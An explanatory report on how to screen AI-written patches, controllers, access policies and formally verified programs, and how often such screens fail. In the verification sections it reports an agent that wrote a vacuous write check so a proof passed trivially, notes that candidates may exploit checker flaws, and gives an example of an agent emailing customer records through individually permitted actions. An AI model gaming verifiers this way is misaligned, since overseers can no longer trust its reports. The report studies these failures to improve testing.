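But the old program isn't always right. The developers' fix for another OpenSC vulnerability also made the program report an error it had previously ignored. The comparison flags this change even though it was an improvement. A person still has to decide which changes the developers wanted, and that could be a lot of work for thousands of candidates.

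### Memorised patches

Some patches may be correct because the model has seen the answer. Shen and colleagues measured this on SEC-bench, a collection of 300 publicly known vulnerabilities, by comparing each AI-written patch with the developers' patch. Their similarity score, called DiffBLEU, ranges from 0 to 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*.

*T* is the overlap between the symbols in the two patches, and *K* is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords. *S* measures how well the structure of the surrounding code matches, and *D* measures how well its data flow matches. The comparison ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and keeps added lines separate from removed ones. Shen and colleagues counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

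By this standard, 22.0% of the patches from Codex, 24.3% from OpenHands and 27.7% from Claude Code were memorised, an average of about 25%. When the same three models received only the vulnerable code and couldn't explore the project, the average was 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent's wider view of the code helps the model recall the fix.

The models could also have matched the original fixes without remembering them. Many security fixes are a single comparison in an obvious place, and a good agent with access to the whole project would often write the same one on its own. The score measures how similar two patches are, and the models' training data isn't public, so the 25% is better evidence of a memorization risk than of how much the models remembered.

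For PATCHBENCH, Shen and colleagues moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project, then renamed variables and rearranged the code so that the original patch no longer fitted. The share of memorised patches dropped to almost zero. Codex's patches still blocked the original proof-of-concept exploit 97.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% on SEC-bench, so Codex probably didn't rely on memorised patches to pass that weak test. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different vulnerabilities.

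### A disputed study of six vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, which it revised in October. This larger experiment covered six recent vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the Exim mail server. Fixing each one required changes in several places. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080.

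| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. They deliberately gave the models guidance of mixed quality. With correct guidance, 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% with wrong guidance. 1Password had originally advertised that 54% of AI-generated patches were flawed, without mentioning the misleading prompts. The revised account mentions the quality of the information in its title and acknowledges that the constraints of the experiment may have reduced the models' performance.

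More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were also fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, user input could reach a component that runs expressions as code. The models often blocked certain characters in the input, although the correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted version. Blocking characters stops the proof-of-concept exploit, but an attacker may find a way to write the attack without them.

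The flyingpenguin post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a harsh critique published before the revision, says that the same two models that wrote the patches also graded them. It adds that, according to the researchers' own paper, the grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post also accuses the company of deliberate deception, but errors in grading can't support so strong a claim.

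An agreement rate of 65.9% doesn't show whether 26.0% is too high or too low. Suppose that people reviewed 100 patches, and that the grader had called 26 of them clean and was wrong about 34. If it had wrongly passed 17 and wrongly failed 17, the total of 26 would still be right. If all 34 mistakes were wrongly failed patches, the true total would be 60. If all 26 passes and 8 of the failures were wrong, only 8 patches would really be clean.

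The errors described in the critique mostly made the AI patches look better than they were. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders used the developers' first fix as their standard, which contained an off-by-one error that the developers soon corrected. The same error appeared in 248 of the 783 AI patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from the reported 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome vulnerability, about 40% of the patches with the right general design only moved the fault elsewhere, and the graders called many of these clean.

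The critique also reports a 65.0% fix rate with correct guidance, while 1Password's revised account reports 31%. Their rates with wrong guidance are nearly the same. The reason for the difference with correct guidance is unclear, so correct guidance could do anything from double to quadruple the success rate.

### Faulty fixes by people

We can't conclude from any of these error rates that people would have done better. The human baseline in METR's study was only 68%. The critique of 1Password points out that the company didn't compare its 26% with anything, and that human developers had introduced the off-by-one error in Linux.

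Released security fixes are often faulty too. In *X.js* (2026), a collection of vulnerabilities in packages for the JavaScript platform Node.js, the proof-of-concept attack still worked on the version listed as fixed for 94 entries. Some of these entries may list the wrong version. But for two packages, the attack also worked on the latest release, which the public record described as safe. One of these packages had more than 980,000 downloads a week.

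*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, a 2026 study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, includes cases where the first fix was incomplete and others where it introduced new faults. It also warns researchers against treating code as safe just because it has been patched.

AI patches are sometimes better than the official repair. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) includes a flaw in Apache InLong, a tool for moving data, that let users perform actions without permission. The official repair missed a second function with the same flaw, `forceDelete`, which remained vulnerable for more than three years. Some AI patches also protected that function, although nobody had asked the models to look at it. For three other faulty official repairs in the study, at least one AI patch blocked the exploit and passed the functional tests. Those patches count as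 plausible by this section's standards, but some may have faults of their own.

### Why the rates can't be combined

Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patch correctness and declined to average the results into one error rate for AI-written patches, because the percentages measure different things. The table shows how much they differ.

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Who or what judged | Result |
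|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Patches that passed the benchmark's tests | Wider tests, then people | About 11% wrong |
| SWE-ABS | Submissions that passed the benchmark's tests | Stronger tests | 19.8% rejected |
| METR | Patches that passed the benchmark's tests | Project maintainers | About half refused, after adjustment |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Two experts | 37.7% wrong |
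| Shen and colleagues, best agent | Patches that blocked the original PoC | Fuzzing, a reference program and project tests | 39% failed |
| 1Password | All patches, except suspected copies | The two models under test | 53.9% left or added a vulnerability |

A failure rate can change several times over depending on the denominator. The best agent on PATCHBENCH failed to produce a valid patch for 41% of the 213 tasks. Among its patches that blocked the original PoC, 39% failed the full validation, which is the relevant rate for someone who tests only against that PoC. About 7% of the patches that passed the full validation were still faulty, and this rate is the relevant one for someone who already runs it.

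Such figures are easy to misquote. 1Password's summary stated that 20% of AI patches change the application's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability", but the 20.1% is a share of all patches. Of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, 44% changed other behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite the AI Cyber Challenge study as finding that 16% to 38% of patches were wrong, but the lower number seems to come from the competition's scoring and the higher one from the experts' review.

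The patches were also judged by different standards. A maintainer may reject a patch for its style, which fuzzing doesn't test, and may miss a crash that fuzzing could find.

Several of the samples favoured difficult cases. Shen and colleagues picked vulnerabilities where the obvious fix is in the wrong place, and 1Password picked ones that needed changes in many places. Wang and colleagues inspected only patches that already looked suspicious, so their result of 22 wrong patches out of 77 is a poor estimate of the error rate for patches in general unless adjusted for how the sample was chosen. The models date from 2024 to 2026, and a newer model can have a lower error rate on the same tests.

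The studies aren't independent. Wang and colleagues, SWE-ABS and METR all used SWE-bench Verified, as did Ahmed and colleagues in their experiment on patches revised until a test passed. If a task there has weak tests, all four may have counted the same weakness.

Developers can estimate their own false-acceptance rate by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the patches their screen has accepted. If 20 of 100 turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Reviewers miss some faults, so the real figure may be higher. The estimate applies only to the same kind of task, screen and AI system, so a developer who changes any of these needs a new sample.

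## Screening policies that act over time

A tester can usually check a patch one input at a time, because each run starts afresh. But a controller's actions change the state it meets next, so a test of a controller is a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to the end. The controller being tested therefore partly determines which states the test covers.

### Errors that carry forward

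Suppose a steering policy makes 1,000 decisions on a drive. While the car is in its lane, each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it out. If the policy always steers back at the next step, the car spends an average of 0.1 steps per drive out of its lane. If the policy can't recover, a car that leaves its lane at step 200 stays out for the remaining 800 steps, and the average rises to about 48 steps.

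For a small error rate ε and a drive of *T* steps, the first average is about ε*T* and the second is about ε*T*²/2. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and quadruples the second. A tester who checks only single decisions made while the car is in its lane would measure the same error rate for both policies.

### Tests gathered under another policy

Developers often have recordings of an older controller and can check what a new candidate would do in each recorded state. This check can miss failures in states the old controller rarely reached. For example, if the old controller kept to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain few states near the edge, where a candidate that drifts will spend much of its time.

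Testing with random actions has a similar problem. Suppose the tests choose left or right with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the candidate always goes right. At each step, the candidate's action is twice as likely in use as in testing. Over the whole run, these factors multiply to 2²⁰, so the random tests produce the candidate's trajectory about once in a million runs. The earlier bound on the failure rate in use, *c* times the rate in testing, still holds, but *c* is about a million, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

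### The cart and the missing wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, preprint, August 2026) measured what can happen when the tests and the policy visit different states. The candidates are *world models*, programs that predict the next state from the current state and an action. A planner uses the accepted program to choose actions, so the program doesn't control anything directly.

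In the main example, a cart moves along a line with position *x* and velocity *v*. Every tenth of a second the planner chooses a push *a* between −1 and 1, and the cart moves as follows:

*v*′ = *v* + 0.1(3*a* − 0.3*v*), *x*′ = *x* + 0.1*v*′.

There is also a wall, and the cart stops there if *x*′ would reach or pass it. Each run lasts 80 steps, and the cart starts near zero. It earns a small reward left of −6. There is a larger reward right of 12, but the wall blocks the way to it.

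The acceptance test compares the world model with the true simulator on 40 runs of random pushes, and the two must agree at every step. If a random run touches the wall with probability *r*, all *N* runs miss it with probability

(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

This is the earlier formula for a faulty candidate passing by luck, applied to whole runs instead of single inputs. A world model that omits the wall is exactly right everywhere else, so requiring closer agreement doesn't help catch it.

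The planner tries many sequences of pushes in the world model, makes the first push of the best one, and then plans again. With a correct model, it goes left and scores 17.77 on average. The table shows the results for a model that has no wall.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's average score without the wall in its model |
|---|---|---|---|
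| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

The planner hit the wall in all 20 runs for every wall position. In its model, the route to the larger reward was clear, so it moved right, got stuck, and kept choosing the same route until the run ended. With the wall at 8, about one random run in 90 reaches the wall.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it write the world model from a sample of 40 runs and equations that omitted the wall. In 20 samples the cart never touched the wall, and all 20 resulting programs left it out. They all passed the acceptance test, and the planner got stuck every time. No learner could have inferred the wall from those samples alone. When a sample did include a contact, the models worked out the rule in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and a similar pendulum.

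These experiments used the same 40 runs to guide each program and then to certify it. Of 650 programs that passed this way, including some for other simulated systems, 40 failed on a fresh set of 40 random runs. But with the wall at 8, there is still a 40% chance that both sets miss it. Four of the pendulum programs modeled the real stop correctly but included a second one that does not exist. The fresh runs exposed only one of these programs, because for the other three no run went near the nonexistent stop.

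Running the planner itself in the true simulator would have exposed the missing wall on the first attempt. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), the companion preprint on board-game-like problems, also recommends testing on the states that competent play reaches.

These results come from three small simulated systems, all built to study this failure, so they don't show how common it is elsewhere. A second kind of planner was hardly affected because its search rarely extended far enough to find the imaginary route, though such a planner could also miss a real reward. The models also had limited success inferring the rule from contacts. None of 156 attempts succeeded when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region instead of a point on a line.

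### Hundreds of millions of miles

Testing a driving policy on real roads avoids most of these problems, since the policy is tested in the states that its own driving leads to. But it takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence *C* is

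*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

With *R* = 0.9999999891 and *C* = 0.95, this gives about 275 million miles, matching the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is low enough, would require about 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

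Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would support a claim of a lower injury rate.

The formula treats every mile as an independent trial of the same policy, but in practice developers update the software and move into new cities. A developer using this method to choose the best of 10,000 driving programs would need about 1.1 billion death-free miles from each, by the same union bound as before.

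In 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. By March 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to the total mileage on its safety dashboard. Even with no deaths over that distance, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 1.36 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

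The evidence on less extreme crashes is much stronger. The dashboard reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark for the same areas. That is 47 fewer, which implies about three instead of the expected 50. These are the company's own figures, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed. Quartz also cites analysts who caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

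Data from a single city provide less evidence about rarer, more serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none.

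### Making rare failures common

In simulation, a tester can make dangerous events more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If *P*(*τ*) is the normal probability of a trajectory *τ* and *Q*(*τ*) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated failure probability after *n* runs is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*τ*)/*Q*(*τ*) over the runs that failed.

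Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes sharply and the radar loses track of it on the same trip. If the two events are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the crash probability is one in a million. If the tester raises both probabilities to one half, about a quarter of the runs end in a crash. To correct for the raised probabilities, the tester weights each crash by (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, which brings the estimate back to about one in a million. Estimating the probability to within 20% takes about 290 runs this way, compared with about 96 million ordinary ones.

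The saving depends on knowing which events to make more frequent. If the altered simulation never produces some kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out. On long trajectories the ratio *P*/*Q* is a product of many factors, so a few runs can have enormous weights, and the estimate may look stable but be too low until one of these runs occurs.

The estimate also takes its probabilities from the simulator. Suppose the simulator treats the two events in the example as independent, but heavy rain causes both. It rains heavily on 1% of trips, and on those trips each event has a 10% chance. Each event still happens on one trip in a thousand, but both happen together on one in 10,000, so the true risk is a hundred times the estimate of one in a million. Running more simulations would not correct this error.

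*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. In Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the system under test was a prototype that warns aircraft of collisions, and the failures were near misses in mid-air. A second program chooses disturbances in the simulation and learns by trial and error which ones lead to failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally as

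maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, ..., *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*,

where the *s* are states, the *a* are disturbances and *E* is the set of failures. Maximising the probability steers the search away from absurd cases, such as ten sensors breaking at once. The method needs no access to the controller's code, and Lee's extension of it searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help to choose between two surviving candidates.

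The search returns a counterexample and its likelihood, not a failure rate. Suppose one controller has a single failing trajectory with probability one in a billion, and another has a million failing trajectories, each with probability one in ten billion. The search would assign a higher likelihood to the first controller's failure, although the second controller fails 100,000 times as often.

Language models can also direct such a search. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a model proposes one input at a time for a simulated system, for example ten throttle and brake settings for a car with an automatic transmission. The simulator returns a score for how close the run came to breaking the specification. If the speed limit is 120 and the car reaches 112, the score could be 8. A negative score means a violation. The prompt contains the ten most recent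 inputs and their scores, which the model uses to choose the next input.

Published screens of AI-written controllers are often much simpler. In *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), a language model wrote functions for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Each function had to pass static checks and then a simulation in which the car ahead behaved randomly, so that the model couldn't tailor its code to one scenario. The three resulting functions kept a distance of about 10 metres and never braked harder than the limit of 5 m/s². This is weak evidence of how they would handle emergencies unless the random behaviour includes many emergencies.

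### Access rules that a solver can check completely

Some decision rules are simple enough to compare without sampling their behaviour. An access-control policy receives a request, which consists of a user, an action, a resource and some context, and either allows or denies it. Amazon's policy language Cedar has no loops, so a tool can translate any two policies in the supported part of the language into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether one policy allows any request that the other denies, and returns such a request as a counterexample if one exists. Otherwise, the two policies agree on every possible request.

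*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) places Cedar's solver tool in the same tradition as Zelkova, which analyses access policies for Amazon's cloud. The paper also describes a newer Amazon service, AgentCore Policy, that translates ordinary language into Cedar and checks the result for general problems such as conflicting rules. The AutoCedar system checks AI-written policies against a target for each requirement.

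In the AutoCedar example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar turns each sentence of the requirements into a short condition, which a person or another model approves. It uses these conditions to calculate a *floor*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling*, the most that it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and the solver compares it with both.

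When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver found a case in which a producer who was not in the band could download an embargoed track. A test in which a stranger tries to download the track would have missed the fault, because the policy denies strangers access even without that rule.

The solver's counterexamples also help the model repair its policy. GPT-5.5 met the whole target on 84 of 100 tasks when it saw the target and had one attempt, on 94 when it could retry with the solver's output, and on all 100 when each failure came with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. Repeated feedback weakens a test set but not this check, because if a policy handles only the counterexamples so far, the solver will find another request on which it fails.

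On 200 tasks with separately prepared reference policies, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar completed 197 of the tasks, and all 197 policies passed their own checks. The 19 that differed from the reference passed because the floor or ceiling they were checked against was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor included requests that the reference denies, so the solver certified policies that gave someone too much access.

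An early misreading can pass every later check. If the system records "band member" as a user's role rather than as membership of a particular band, members of any band can download the album, and the solver will confirm that the policy allows this. A language model wrote the 200 task descriptions from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than real requirements. Ordinary documents probably leave more room for such misreadings.

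Other systems use the solver earlier. *RAISE* (2026) uses symbolic evaluation when training models to write Cedar policies. This could improve the candidate policies, but the final check still requires a correct target.

The software that applies the policy must also be correct. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), Cedar's designers proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, and they compare the model with the running program by testing both on random inputs. That comparison still relies on a finite test set, but one engine serves every policy, and its developers can test it far more heavily than any single candidate.

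Cedar also judges each request separately, so the solver's guarantee doesn't extend to harmful sequences of permitted requests. If an AI agent may read customer records and send email, it can email the records to a stranger even when both rules are as intended. The application could set a flag when the agent reads the records and include it in later requests, so that the policy could refuse the email. The solver would check the policy for both values of the flag, but not whether the application updates it correctly. Similarly, AutoCedar's check on a rate limit before approval confirms only that the rule names a counter and a threshold, not that the application updates the counter correctly.

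## What formal verification adds and what it assumes

A solver can compare two access policies on every possible request because the policy language has no loops. Most programs have loops, so a tool can't simply work through everything they might do. *Formal verification* requires a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

### From a program to logical conditions

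*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. For binary search, the implementation is:

```
low = 0; high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] < x: low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > x: high = mid - 1
    else: return mid
return -1
```

The precondition is that the array `a` is in ascending order and its length *n* fits in a 32-bit integer. The postcondition is that the program returns a position that holds `x`, or −1 if `x` isn't in the array.

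A proof about a loop also needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ `low` ≤ *n* and −1 ≤ `high` ≤ *n* − 1, that every element before position `low` is smaller than `x`, and that every element after position `high` is larger. A verification tool combines all this into *verification conditions*, which are logical formulas without loops:

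1. **Start.** The invariant is true when `low` is 0 and `high` is *n* − 1, because no elements lie outside that range.
2. **Each round.** If the invariant is true before a round, it is true afterwards. For example, if `a[mid]` is smaller than `x`, so is everything before it, because the array is in order. Moving `low` to `mid + 1` is therefore safe.
3. **End.** If the invariant is true and `low` is greater than `high`, then `x` isn't in the array.
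4. **Termination.** Every round that doesn't return makes `high - low` smaller.
5. **Memory.** The position `mid` is always inside the array.
6. **Arithmetic.** Every calculated value fits in 32 bits.

The first two conditions together show that the invariant holds in every round, however many there are, so a few short formulas cover arrays of every length.

A solver checks each condition by searching for values that make it false. For the sixth condition, it can return `low` = `high` = 1,073,741,824. These values satisfy the invariant for a large enough array, but their sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The solver finds these values without building an array of a billion elements.

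All six conditions are true if the midpoint is computed as `low + (high - low) / 2` instead. Inside the loop, 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`, so `high - low` is between 0 and `high` and can't overflow. Adding half of it to `low` gives a value between `low` and `high`, which also fits.

The proof could still fail if the invariant were too weak. Without the condition 0 ≤ `low`, the invariant would allow `low` = −2 and `high` = 2,147,483,646, whose difference overflows. No run reaches those values, but the tool would reject the correct program until someone added that condition.

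The sixth condition arises only if the tool models numbers as the machine stores them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, note that the verification language Dafny uses mathematical types throughout, while Verus, a verifier for Rust, must also handle overflow in Rust's own number types. With unbounded integers, `(low + high) / 2` meets the first five conditions and the proof succeeds. If a developer then rewrites the verified program in Java with ordinary `int` variables, the overflow fault comes back, because the proof did not check for it.

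Dafny and Verus send their conditions to an automatic solver, and the programmer supplies invariants and other hints. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes the proof steps and the system checks each one. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues point out that solvers handle only limited kinds of problem and are hard to debug when they fail, whereas the intermediate steps in Lean let a language model see where a proof went wrong.

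### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* lies between testing and proof, and needs no invariant. The tool copies the body of the loop a fixed number of times, turns the result into a formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the specification. If there isn't one, the program is correct on every input within the bound. This may cover billions of inputs, but it gives no information beyond the bound.

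With a bound of one round, the tool cannot find the overflow in the original binary search, because `low` starts at 0 and the first sum always fits. A bound of two rounds is enough, provided that the tool allows arrays of any length. If the tester limits arrays to 1,000 elements to keep the formula small, the tool misses the overflow however many rounds it checks.

Sometimes the bound covers every possible run. Each round of the repaired search leaves at most half of the remaining elements, so 31 rounds are enough for any array that a 32-bit integer can index. The tool can confirm that a 32nd round is impossible, which makes the bounded check a complete proof. Many controllers have no such limit, and one that runs the motor wrongly after its thousandth start would pass a check of the first 999 starts.

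### A proof for each candidate

In 1997 George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code*, in which a program from an untrusted source arrives with a proof of its safety and the receiver only has to check the proof. This suits AI-generated candidates because finding a proof may take hours and many failed attempts, but checking it is usually much quicker and doesn't depend on how the AI system found it.

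The main advantage of formal verification over random tests is that false acceptances don't build up by chance. If the specification is right and the checker is sound, faulty candidates have no valid proof, so none pass, however many are checked. Detailed feedback doesn't help a faulty candidate pass, as with the solver's check on access policies.

But a gap in the specification or the checker affects the whole pool. If the extractor's specification doesn't cover sibling directories and 300 of 10,000 candidates mishandle them, all 300 could receive valid proofs. Generating more candidates also gives an AI system more chances to find a gap. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the checker, a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

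Requiring proof can also reject correct programs, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that a program is wrong. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, Egolf and Tripakis (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and conventional synthesis tools to write small recursive functions. Their system searched for counterexamples first and attempted a proof only if it found none. It solved 30 of 32 tasks, but the automatic prover confirmed only 17 of the solutions. People proved the other 13 by hand, so a screen that accepted only automatic proofs would have rejected 13 correct programs.

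### How often AI systems succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They tested nine models on thousands of tasks, mostly single functions. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
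|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 24.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| At least one of the nine | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |

The last row combines nine models. This would be risky with ordinary tests, because each extra model adds chances for a wrong solution to pass by luck, but here a solution counts only if the verifier accepts it.

The columns aren't a fair comparison of the languages, since the tasks differ and many are translations. The low Lean scores may also reflect models that had learned mathematical proofs rather than proofs about programs. All these models date from 2025, and newer systems do much better:

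| Benchmark | What the system writes | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof hints for existing programs | 68% in 2024 | 92.7% |
| VERINA, in Lean | Proofs, or programs with proofs | 4.9% in one attempt, 20.1% with up to 64 rounds of feedback | 93.1% |
| AlgoVeri | Programs and proofs | 40.3% | 84.4% |
| CLEVER, in Lean | Specifications, programs and proofs | 0.6% | 36.6% |

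The 2026 DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026). The VERINA and AlgoVeri results come from *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The earlier VERINA figures are for proofs alone, while Agarwal and colleagues' system also wrote the program, so the two sets of VERINA results aren't strictly comparable.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets the hardest requirement in the table. A model had to write a specification from an ordinary description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that it met the reference. The systems tested solved only one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran three newer coding agents on the same problems and report in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that the best agents solved up to 59.

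Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In another 13 problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the scoring rejected any specification based on a different reading from the reference. The three agents succeeded on 75.2% to 96.2% of the problems with sound starting material.

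Most of these tasks are small. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks require producing whole verified repositories in Lean, points out that a change to one implementation can invalidate proofs in many other files. Success on single functions may therefore poorly predict success on large projects.

### Writing the program and the proof together

Formal verification is already feasible for some larger systems. Agarwal and colleagues' AI system wrote key-value stores that keep copies of data on several machines. Each of the seven specifications sets a rule about what a client may see when it reads data, for example that it must always see its own earlier writes. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the many orders in which messages can arrive.

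Coding agents usually write the program first and try to prove it correct afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues' system develops the program and its proof together. It can leave parts of both unfinished, and Rocq still checks whether the existing parts fit together. If the proof gets stuck, the system can change the program's design.

This mattered for a specification from Chapar, an earlier verified store. The first design kept each machine's data as one large object, so the proof had to cover every key and message at once, and it stalled. The system then gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into one case per key. It finished in 10 hours for $148. Experts had spent 9 to 12 months on the original proof.

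The system met all seven specifications in at least two of three runs each, at an average of about $106 and 6.8 hours per specification. Codex and Claude Code each met two under the same budget. When the researchers made their system settle on a program before starting the proof, it solved only one specification in most of its runs.

They also tried generating many candidates without proofs. Codex received the formal specification for each of four properties and selected the best of 100 implementations. Only one of the four selected programs was correct, and none were correct when Codex received a description in ordinary language instead.

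Proving 10,000 candidates at $106 each would cost over a million dollars. A developer would normally run cheap tests first and attempt proofs only for the few that pass, or ask for just one proved program. Small tasks can be cheap. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis paid about $40 for 433 controllers from GPT-5 in the format that worked better, though checking them cost extra and many were wrong.

### Proofs about patches to real projects

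Existing Python projects pose a different problem, because a patch usually calls unverified functions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They modelled only the code that each fix changes and used *axioms*, statements that the proof takes as true, to describe the functions that code calls.

In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the calculated box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. The fix calls an existing function to get the points, and the proof assumes as an axiom that, in one mode, this function returns all of them in order. The proof shows that the loop finds the right box if the axiom is true.

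Claude Opus 4.8 passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. Ma and colleagues then had AI auditors try to write new tests that the developers' fix passed and the model's patch failed. The model's patches survived this audit on only 58.2% of the tasks. Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8-point difference as the share of passing patches that the audit overturned, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The audit overturned about 32% of the passing patches, and some of those may be acceptable alternatives to the developers' fix.

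The next experiment used three verification tools to compare specifications the model wrote with ones Ma and colleagues supplied. The figures are percentages of the 500 tasks.

| Setting | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own specification: patch passes hidden tests | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Supplied specification: patch passes hidden tests | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Supplied specification: patch passes and its model verifies | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
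| Specifications by the model that pass an audit | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The model's success rate rose by about ten percentage points when it was given a correct specification, but not when it wrote its own. Part of the gain came from being told which functions to change, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%. The supplied specifications may also have included details that the task description left unspecified, because the AI agents that wrote them had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests.

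The model's specifications failed the audit mostly because they covered too little. They described some of the functions correctly but left the rest unconstrained. On average, 42.5% of the specifications had this fault, far more than had any other fault. A proof based on such a specification can be valid even if the patch doesn't fix the problem.

### What a specification leaves out

VERINA has a simple example of how much one missing condition matters. A program must remove the element at position 2, counting from zero, from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The specification requires the result to be one element shorter, the elements before position 2 to stay the same, and those after it to move one place left. Without the last condition, a verifier would accept a program that returns 1, 2, 0, 0.

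Such gaps are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. In each case, the verifier correctly checked the solution against the specification, but the specification differed from what the task's creators intended.

A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that a program can satisfy it without doing anything useful. In one case, Agarwal and colleagues found that an agent had written a store whose check on write operations always returned false. This made the consistency theorem trivially true, presumably because no write ever went through, so they added an audit for such solutions. In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, a controller could have met its specification by reaching a state with no next step, so they told the verifier to require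 a next step from every state.

CLEVER requires a proof that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference, but even this check can fail if no program can satisfy the reference. All unsatisfiable specifications are logically equivalent, so a model could get credit for writing any of them.

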